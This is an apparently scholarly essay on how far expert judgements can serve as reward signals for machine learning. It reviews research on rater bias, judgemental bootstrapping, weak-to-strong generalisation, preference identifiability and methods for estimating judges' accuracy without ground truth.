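Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, thousands of volunteers answered questions that mostly resolved within a year, and saw their accuracy scores as the answers came in. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of the forecasters who ranked in the top 2% one year did so again the next. If rankings had depended only on luck, about 2% of them would have. So some people can forecast politics well, at least over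 months and with regular scoring.

Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements were good. They looked for where their views differed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reported that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if her environment is regular enough for the cues she sees to predict what follows, and if she has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Her confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy, because people also feel confident in environments where there is nothing to learn.

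Judging whether a robot's grip on a box is firm meets both conditions. Friction and weight behave the same way from one attempt to the next, and a nudge shows within a second whether the grip holds. Someone who guessed before every nudge would soon learn which grips look firmer than they are.

Judging whether a chatbot's reply will help a suicidal person meets neither condition well. The same sentence may comfort one reader and drive another away, and the effect may take weeks to show. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated replies to fictional people, so they could never find out whether a reply helped. Their clinical experience counts for something, but in a clinic they can watch a patient's face and ask another question. Even there, they get incomplete feedback, because some of the patients they fail never come back.

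Many experts fall between these cases. Kahneman and Klein note that a professional may have real skill at some parts of her job and none at others that feel the same to her. A surgeon sees at once when she has cut a blood vessel, but a leak from a badly placed row of staples may take days to appear. When she reviews a colleague's video, she may never learn how the patient did. Her judgement of bleeding is therefore probably better than her judgement of staples, and a single score for the operation mixes the two.

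### Biases in judging performance

Experts can be biased even when they judge often and their calls can be checked. Baseball umpires judge thousands of pitches a season, and cameras record where each one went. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that, for pitches in the same location, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch. The effect was more than twice as large for pitches near the edge of the zone. A researcher can turn an order effect like this into noise by shuffling the clips of behaviour that an expert judges. A judge who watches a robot learn live has to see its attempts in order, and good attempts mostly follow other good attempts, so the effect may not average out.

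Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge what someone did. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the care was described in the same words. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. This is an error only if the reviewers were supposed to judge the decisions and not the results.

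A known name has a similar effect. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the novice's name. The Michigan surgeons rated anonymous videos, which protected their ratings from this bias. Reviewers of AI systems need the same protection because they may expect more from a well-known model.

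The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression of someone to influence judgements of their particular qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), using officers' ratings of their men. Ratings for physique correlated at 0.31 with ratings for intelligence and at 0.39 with ratings for leadership, and Thorndike thought the qualities themselves were less closely related than that. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and for boundaries, which correlated at 0.90, may be a modern example. The halo effect is especially harmful when the learner wants to know how much each feature matters, because scores on eight factors may reflect only two or three separate opinions.

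Fluent delivery can make teaching seem more effective than it is. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two versions of a short science lecture, in which the instructor either spoke fluently and kept eye contact or slumped over notes and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version rated the instructor as more effective and expected to remember more, but they did not remember significantly more when tested. The raters were students, so an experienced teaching inspector might judge better. A judge of robots with this bias would add a constant bonus for smooth appearance, which score regression would learn without any sign of error.

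### Robots on video

Simulated robots offer a check that surgery can't, because the simulator records every position and force. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot on it and revises it after seeing the results. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. They compared their ratings with the score from each benchmark's program.

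| Benchmark | Typical task | Correlation of ratings with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm presses a button | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | A simple simulated body moves about | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot scratches a patient's itch | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 |

Across all the benchmarks, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 with each other but at only 0.58 with the benchmark. The researchers attributed the weak results partly to the limits of video. A video shows whether a button has been pressed, but it doesn't show contact force, and it is hard to judge how fast a badly moving humanoid is going forwards. In one case, a robot scratched a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. It scored well on the benchmark's main reward but poorly on a separate one designed to reflect human preferences.

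On HumanoidBench, though, the raters' judgement was sometimes better than the programmed reward. Nine of 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the maximum reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the reward program was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much. The study is small and the researchers were also the raters, but few people would call rocking in place walking, so the raters' correlation of 0.26 with this reward is weak evidence against their judgement.

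So an independently recorded outcome checks the judge only as far as it measures what she was asked to judge. The same caution applies to the surgeons, since a patient can have no complications and still not lose weight.

### When experts write the answers

Machine learning developers often use expert opinion as the standard instead of the outcome. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five machine learning tools. Each tool had performed well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it out. When the managers looked into why, they found that the labels recorded conclusions the experts themselves could be quite uncertain about. In daily work, experts deal with that uncertainty through practical methods of investigation that the labels left out.

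Good scores against the labels couldn't have revealed this, because a tool that reproduces an expert's mistake is scored as correct. But a field study of one hospital can't show how much the labels contributed to the disappointing results, because medical AI can also fail when a new hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the training data.

Physics gives a cleaner test, since anyone with enough skill can redo a calculation. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six sets of test questions. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions written by subject experts, they examined 98 questions on which graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The model was at fault in eight. Graders had rejected a correct answer in four, and in the other 86 the question or its official answer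 was defective.

Those 98 questions were the most likely to be bad, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole test. The auditors checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which researchers in condensed matter theory had written, regardless of how the model had done on them. They repaired 29 and discarded one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs were needed because the question left out an assumption its author took for granted, not because the answer was wrong. A question in another of the tests asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert can write such a question, answer it correctly by her own convention, and mark down everyone who uses the other.

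In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists supplied 50 unpublished research problems with solutions, many adapted from calculations in their own recent papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the organisers asked the specialists to check, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers to those problems all proved correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

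These specialists were working in their own fields on problems they had chosen, and a typical problem would take a specialist about a day or less. They could also recognise their mistakes once someone pointed them out, because a derivation can settle who is right. But they rechecked their work only because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra had made the same mistake as the specialist, their answers would have matched and the organisers would have had no reason to question either.

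## Can a learned reward be more accurate than the expert it came from?

Many of the formulas that predicted better than professionals used records of past outcomes, but a formula can also beat an expert when it is fitted by regression to her judgements alone. Psychologists call this judgemental bootstrapping. It amounts to score regression, with the fitted formula then used in place of the expert.

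### Formulas against the people they imitate

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's predictions at 0.31. The margin was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

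The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971, from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same students. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25 with those later ratings. But Dawes notes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. A correlation from 23 people is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

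Later reviews strengthened the evidence for this finding. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 tasks, or 249 in the version published in 2008. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, while the formulas fitted to their judgments averaged 0.64. Most of the tasks took place in laboratories, and the 0.64 estimate is slightly too high because it comes from the same cases used to set the formulas' weights.

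*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and excludes studies that gave judges feedback. The formulas were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. Their advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. So it isn't clear that a formula fitted to an expert's judgements is more accurate than the expert.

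### The lens model equation

An equation from the 1960s explains when the formula wins. It belongs to the lens model, which treats features as a lens through which a judge sees the outcome. Fit two formulas to the same features, one to predict the judge's scores and one to predict the outcomes. If every quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

score = Rₛ × (judge's formula) + √(1 − Rₛ²) × (leftover in the score)
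outcome = Rₑ × (outcome formula) + √(1 − Rₑ²) × (leftover in the outcome)

Multiply the two lines and take the average. Least squares makes the leftovers uncorrelated with every feature, so the cross terms vanish, which leaves

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her scores and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the outcomes from the features.
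- Rₛ is how closely the judge follows her own formula.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions.
- C is the correlation between the two leftovers. It is positive if the judge knows something about the outcome that a weighted sum of the features misses.

Replacing the judge with her formula sets Rₛ to 1 and removes the second term, so the formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ.

Suppose the outcomes correlate at 0.6 with the best formula for predicting them from the features, the judge's judgements correlate at 0.7 with her own formula, and the two formulas' predictions correlate at 0.9. If she knows nothing beyond the features (C = 0), her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38 and her formula's is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Her formula is more accurate because the only part of her judgements it leaves out is noise.

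Now suppose she does have some knowledge outside the features, and C is 0.3. Her accuracy rises by 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.17, to 0.55. The formula's accuracy stays at 0.54, because it leaves out her extra knowledge along with her noise. With these numbers, she is as accurate as the formula when C is about 0.28.

In Goldberg's data, applying the typical psychologist's weights with perfect consistency raised accuracy by about 0.07, and leaving out what the psychologist knew beyond the weighted sum lowered it by about 0.05.

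The equation also suggests why experts are harder to beat than novices. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. The formula's advantage was also smaller when judges had to work out the features instead of receiving a list of values. Someone watching a video of a robot or an operation also has to work out the features, so studies in which judges were given the values probably overstate what a reward learner can gain.

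### How much of the expert is in the formula?

Bowman, Goldberg and Dawes all explained bootstrapping as distilling an expert's policy from her inconsistent behaviour. Dawes later tested this explanation with his colleague Bernard Corrigan by drawing the weights at random. They put all the features on a common scale, pointed each one in the direction that should predict a better outcome, and gave it a random positive weight. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome for five sets of judgements:

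| Task | Judge | Judge's formula | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse under an invented rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

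Random weights did about as well as the weights inferred from the judges, and equal weights did better every time. The gain in these tasks therefore came mostly from consistency. The experts contributed mainly their knowledge of which features mattered and in which direction.

Dawes explains that different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. If X and Y are uncorrelated features with equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. That is reassuring for someone ranking applicants, but less so for someone training an agent, because an agent that can add one unit of either feature will choose Y under the first formula and X under the second.

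How researchers scale the features also matters. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgements classified 72% correctly. Goldberg found that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the formulas. 72% of the refitted formulas were more accurate than the loan officer they were fitted to. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly.

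### What fitting keeps and what it throws away

Bootstrapping corrects only some kinds of error. Dawes wrote in the 1971 paper that the formula captures a judge's valid principles as long as her departures from them aren't systematically related to the features she is considering (quoted in Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions*, 2013). Errors caused by tiredness or boredom usually meet this condition, but if she has a mistaken belief about one of the features, the regression will build it into the weights.

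*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes one of the earliest studies of this kind, in which experts in the 1910s rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A formula fitted to a typical expert closely matched the experts' predictions but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. They also agreed substantially with one another, so averaging their ratings wouldn't have helped much.

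An expert can weight features wrongly even when those features predict the outcome. In a 1972 study that Dawes describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The recorded features did predict survival when a regression fitted to the survival times weighted them. But a formula fitted to the doctors' overall ratings predicted survival no better than the ratings themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann list its advantage as −0.01.

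Removing noise can even make a biased judge's decisions worse. Armstrong mentions experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against surprising new findings, and remarks that researchers with such findings should hope for unreliable reviewers. A noisy reviewer will sometimes accept a good paper that the same reviewer would reject if they were consistent.

A reward model fitted to scores works in the same way. It reduces the noise in the judge's scores, keeps any bias that follows the features, and discards whatever she noticed that the features leave out. Daniel and colleagues trained a robot hand using features based only on fingertip forces. If a rater marked a grasp down because it had dented the cardboard, and the dent didn't affect the measured forces, the reward model would have treated her lower score as noise. A neural network trained on video would omit less and could learn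 rules that aren't weighted sums, but it would also have more ways to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

Averaging several judges' ratings may improve accuracy more than fitting a formula to one judge's ratings. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula fitted to one psychologist. A formula fitted to the average rating was slightly less accurate than the average itself, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula could remove little more, and it left out some of what the psychologists knew.

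### Strong models with weaker teachers

Machine learning researchers have revived the question for models that learn from weaker models. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models, or students, could outperform their weaker teachers, a result the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. A pretrained student may already have knowledge that its teacher lacks, so it can do more than remove noise from the teacher's labels. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes a persistent gap between these students and models trained on ground-truth labels.

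How far a student can surpass its teacher depends on the kind of errors in the labels. If they are independent from case to case, a weak label is worth a fixed fraction of a correct one. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which deals with medical images labelled by AI models, expresses this as

effective number of labels = correct labels + λ × weak labels

With λ = 0.2, a thousand weak labels are as useful as 200 correct ones. Under this model, more labels always help, and with enough of them the student reaches the lowest achievable error.

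Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. Burns and colleagues recommended training the student only briefly on the weak labels, so that it would rely partly on what it already knew. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its statistical framework, this method doesn't converge on the right answer even with unlimited labels. The student's earlier training and the teacher's labels are both biased, and mixing two biased sources doesn't generally give an unbiased result.

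According to the theoretical work reviewed in *Trust Functions*, a student inherits its teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows it to correct them. For example, if a teacher wrongly passes a few tilted grasps that closely resemble others it correctly failed, the student can learn the general pattern and judge them all correctly. If the teacher passes every tilted grasp, the labels contain nothing to correct the mistake. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore differ in usefulness, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about choosing a teacher by what the student will inherit. The danger is greater when the student has to handle unfamiliar cases, where confidently wrong labels can make its training fail altogether.

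Whether a student becomes more accurate than its teacher also depends on the amount of data and training. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, trained a weak model on 5,000 correctly labelled artificial examples and used its labels to train a stronger one. With 75 labels, the student reproduced every label but was only about as accurate as its teacher on new examples. With 2,000, it was more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it did well early on and then got worse with more training, presumably because it began learning the teacher's mistakes as well as the general pattern. The researchers could see the decline because they had correct labels to test against.

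### Beating the judge or beating the demonstrations

An agent trained on a learned reward may outperform all the behaviour the judge scored. Haug and colleagues report this for their method, but the result doesn't show that the reward is more accurate than the judge.

Suppose the judge who weights grip stability 4 and smooth appearance 1 has scored only two grasps, one stable but jerky and the other smooth but loose. An agent trained on her recovered weights finds a grasp that is both stable and smooth, worth 5. This is better than either grasp she scored, but she would have given it a 5 too. The agent could also improve on the grasps she scored using a reward less accurate than her judgement. If the regression had given both features a weight of 3, the agent would still have chosen the same grasp.

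To show that a reward is more accurate than its judge, researchers have to compare both with the same independent outcome, as Goldberg did with the diagnoses. The experiments by Haug and colleagues couldn't have shown this, because they had no human judge.

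## If the judgement is the only signal, can its errors be found?

Goldberg could compare psychologists with their formulas because hospitals had already diagnosed the patients. Designers who train a robot on an expert's scores often have no such record. They can still look for errors by asking her to score the same behaviour again, asking other experts, or including a few cases whose correct scores they already know.

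### A bias that fits perfectly

The judge in the earlier example scored grasps on grip stability and smooth appearance, with correct weights of 4 and 1, and made small random errors. Suppose instead that she makes no random errors but always overvalues smooth appearance by 2.

| Feature sums of the grasp | Correct score | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
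| (1, 1) | 5 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Fitted weights | (4, 1) | (4.17, 0.67) | (4, 3) |
| Gap between scores and predictions | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The weights (4, 3) reproduce the biased judge's scores exactly, so designers who picked the judge whose scores were easiest to fit would pick her over the honest but noisy one.

The mistake changes the agent's choice between a firm, jerky grasp with sums (1, 0) and a smooth grasp that is half as firm, with sums (0.5, 1). With the fitted weights, their values are 4 and 5, so the agent picks the smooth grasp. Their correct values are 4 and 3, so this choice loses 1 in value. An agent trained on the noisy judge's scores would have valued them at 4.17 and 2.75 and correctly chosen the firm one.

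Asking the judge to score the same grasps again doesn't reveal her bias, because the bias is the same each time. Two scores for the same grasp can differ only because of noise, and this judge would give 4, 3 and 7 every time.

Scores for new grasps don't help either, because the designers can recover only the sum of the correct weights and whatever the judge adds to them. Correct weights of (4, 1) with a bonus of (0, 2) give the same scores as (4, 3) with no bonus, or (1, 3) with a bonus of (3, 0). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models for language models are likely to absorb bias in this way when it pushes raters' preferences in a consistent direction, and that a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent it. In its illustration, the bias moves the chance of preferring one of two responses from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives one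 response a lead of ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 when the two should be equal. Distinguishing 0.53 from 0.50 with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 comparisons, and the designers would still need to know that 0.50 was correct.

A bias that doesn't follow the features shows up as error in the fit. Suppose the judge gives the bonus for smoothness only when the grip is loose, so her scores are 4, 3 and 5. No pair of weights fits these scores exactly, and the best pair misses each by 0.67. If she gives the same scores a week later, noise can't explain the misses. But the designers still don't know that she is wrong. Smoothness may matter less once the grip is firm, in which case they were wrong to assume a weighted sum.

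### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem exists in a general form. They imagine an observer who can already predict everything a person will do and wants to know what she is trying to achieve. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her mistakes. The observer sees the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Scoring is also behaviour, so a judge's planner would be the rule that turns her values into scores.

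Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a person's planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour anyway. Watching her in a second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity if she acts optimally, but it may not help if she makes mistakes, because she may make different ones there.

Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

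- She wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- She wants to take exactly the actions she takes.
- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always picks the worst one available.

Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for that behaviour. The three absurd explanations add only a few instructions to that program.

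Any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the person pursues the opposite of what she wants. The biased judge might value grasps at (4, 3) and report her opinion, or value them at (−4, −3) and report the reverse. The second explanation adds little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the shortest ones. For instance, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is less convincing. Any program that reproduces human behaviour would be very long, so an account of what people really want and where they make mistakes might still be among the shortest. But its mirror image would then be just as short, and we couldn't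 use simplicity to choose between them.

Modest assumptions may be enough to find the errors. People constantly work out what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They hope that a minimal set, plus enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

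How much an assumption about the judge helps depends on the error. Assuming that she gives higher scores to grasps she thinks are better rules out the possibility that she reports the reverse of her opinion. It doesn't settle whether smoothness deserves a weight of 1 or 3, because a judge who overrates smoothness also gives higher scores to the grasps she thinks are better. Uncontroversial assumptions like this one rule out only implausible explanations. To find an ordinary bias, someone has to say how much weight smoothness deserves, or at least why the judge might overrate it.

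Assuming that people are too rational also causes errors. In the comments under his post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Stuart_Armstrong imagines someone forced at gunpoint to report being maximally happy. A learner that assumes people are perfectly rational would infer that this person enjoys being threatened.

An observer who can intervene has more evidence than one who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user mistakes half of each option's failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then seems to succeed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. The user picks exactly as an unbiased user would if the apparent success rates were the real ones. Biechy and colleagues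 prove that no method based on the picks alone can tell these two users apart better than by guessing.

Their observer can do better when the user has confirmation bias and dismisses failures of an option she already believes in. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, whereas a user with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. But this test requires control over the results, and it detects only some biases. A user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure would react to the failures as an unbiased user does.

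### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With several judges, designers can estimate each one's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to analyse medical records, where several observers may record a patient's condition differently. According to the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, the model estimates the true category of each case, how common each category is, and how likely each judge is to give each response for each true category.

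The algorithm starts from a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote. It works out how often each judge disagrees with that guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

A simple case can be solved by hand. Three judges pass or fail a large set of grasps, half of which are good. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the grasps, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Let p be a judge's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for good and bad grasps. Rescale it to a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

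agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + a₁a₂)/2

and therefore a₁a₂ = 2 × agreement − 1. The three agreement rates give

a₁a₂ = 0.48
a₁a₃ = 0.32
a₂a₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used this triplet method to combine rough automatic labels. The method matched or beat earlier ones and estimated the accuracies 170 times faster on average.

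The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the three accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image again, because judges who are usually wrong can agree with one another as often as judges who are usually right. Assuming that the judges do better than chance rules out the negative root.

### When the judges share a mistake

The assumption of independent errors is much harder to justify. Suppose that all three judges believe a grasp is good if it looks smooth and bad if it looks jerky, and that this rule is right for 75% of grasps. The judges differ only in how often they identify smoothness correctly, at 90%, 80% and 70%. Their agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%, and the method again estimates their accuracies as 90%, 80% and 70%. But judge 1 is now right about whether a grasp is good only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time,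 and the others 65% and 60%. The method has correctly measured how well the judges detect smoothness, but the designers care about whether the grasp is good. Adding more judges with the same belief wouldn't change this result.

The method can rank judges in the wrong order if only some of them share their errors. Suppose judge 3 is right 90% of the time, judge 1 is right 70% of the time, and judge 2 copies judge 1. Judges 1 and 2 always agree, and each agrees with judge 3 on 66% of the grasps. The same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for judges 1 and 2, and only 66% for judge 3, who is actually the best. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) notes that this kind of error arises only when the correct labels are missing. Anyone who had those labels could count each judge's mistakes directly, even if some judges copied others.

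Three judges also provide no way to test for copying, because all three agreement rates are needed to estimate the three unknown accuracies. A fourth judge adds three agreement rates but only one unknown, which leaves two checks. These could reveal a pair who copy each other, but not a belief that all four judges share.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that advisers' errors may be nearly independent when the advisers haven't communicated. Without communication they can't copy each other, but experts who have never met may still make the same errors if they learned from the same textbooks. The corn judges of the 1910s largely agreed, yet they put too much weight on the length of the ear.

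AI judges have the same problem to a severe degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.391, and the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

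k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel of nine models reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

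Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four datasets, even with access to the correct labels. Adding judges wouldn't have helped much, since at this correlation the formula limits the effective votes to 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli also found about two effective votes when the models had to pick the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward learner needs. Some of the shared errors on the sentence task may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently, but that wouldn't make the votes any more independent.

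### Deciding whom to trust while learning the reward

A learner can also estimate the reward function and each expert's trustworthiness together. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the difference between the two clips' returns in the Bradley–Terry formula by a trust value α for each expert. A positive α means that the expert's choices follow the shared reward function, and an α near zero means that they are uninformative. A negative α means that the expert consistently prefers the worse clip, so the learner can reverse those choices. The experts don't need to judge the same clips.

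Reversing the sign of the reward function and of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the learner needs another way to tell which experts are reversed. Hosseini and colleagues rely on the majority. They start with a reward of zero and equal trust in every expert, so the larger group determines the direction of the first steps. In simulations with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, the learner found the right reward function in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, it learned to pursue the opposite of the right goal in all 200.

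Few real experts consistently prefer the worse behaviour, so this is a harsher test than most designers will face. A milder bias shared by all the experts is more likely and harder to notice. If every expert overrated smooth behaviour to the same degree, their choices would all fit one reward function and the learner would treat them all as reliable.

### Asking judges to predict one another

The behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 that people should give both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. His Bayesian truth serum scores each answer by

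ln(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

and gives further credit for accurate predictions. If 30% of judges fail a grasp when the judges had predicted 20%, the answer "fail" earns ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The answer "pass", given by 70% when they had predicted 80%, earns −0.13. Prelec proved that in a large group, honesty is each person's best strategy if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence of how common it is. Someone who thinks the grasp is bad will then expect that view to be more common than others predict.

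The method is useful when judges might say what their employer wants to hear. It doesn't help with honest mistakes, such as overvaluing behaviour that looks smooth.

Prelec and two colleagues later adapted the idea to find correct answers, by picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, perhaps 65% will say yes, while the group predicts on average that 75% will. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. This happens because many of the people who know the capital also know that others will get it wrong, while those who are wrong expect most people to agree with them.

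Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can overturn a majority, which Dawid and Skene's method seldom does. But it needs a minority who know better and can foresee the common mistake. If all the judges believe that smooth grasps are good, they will correctly predict that they all agree, so no answer will be more popular than predicted. The method also can't be used with a single judge, because there is no group whose answers the judge can predict.

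### Questions with known answers

The most direct way to find a judge's errors is to include questions whose answers someone already knows. Roger Cooke used this idea to build a method for combining experts' estimates. For each unknown quantity, every expert gives a median estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. She does the same for test questions from her own field, typically about 14, whose answers the organisers know or will learn.

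With 20 test questions, about two answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges and about ten should lie above her medians. If eight fall outside, her ranges are too narrow. If 18 lie above her medians, she is guessing low, because this would happen to an unbiased expert in only about one in 5,000 tests. The test questions can reveal bias, which repetition could not. Cooke's method then gives more weight to the experts whose ranges were accurate and narrow.

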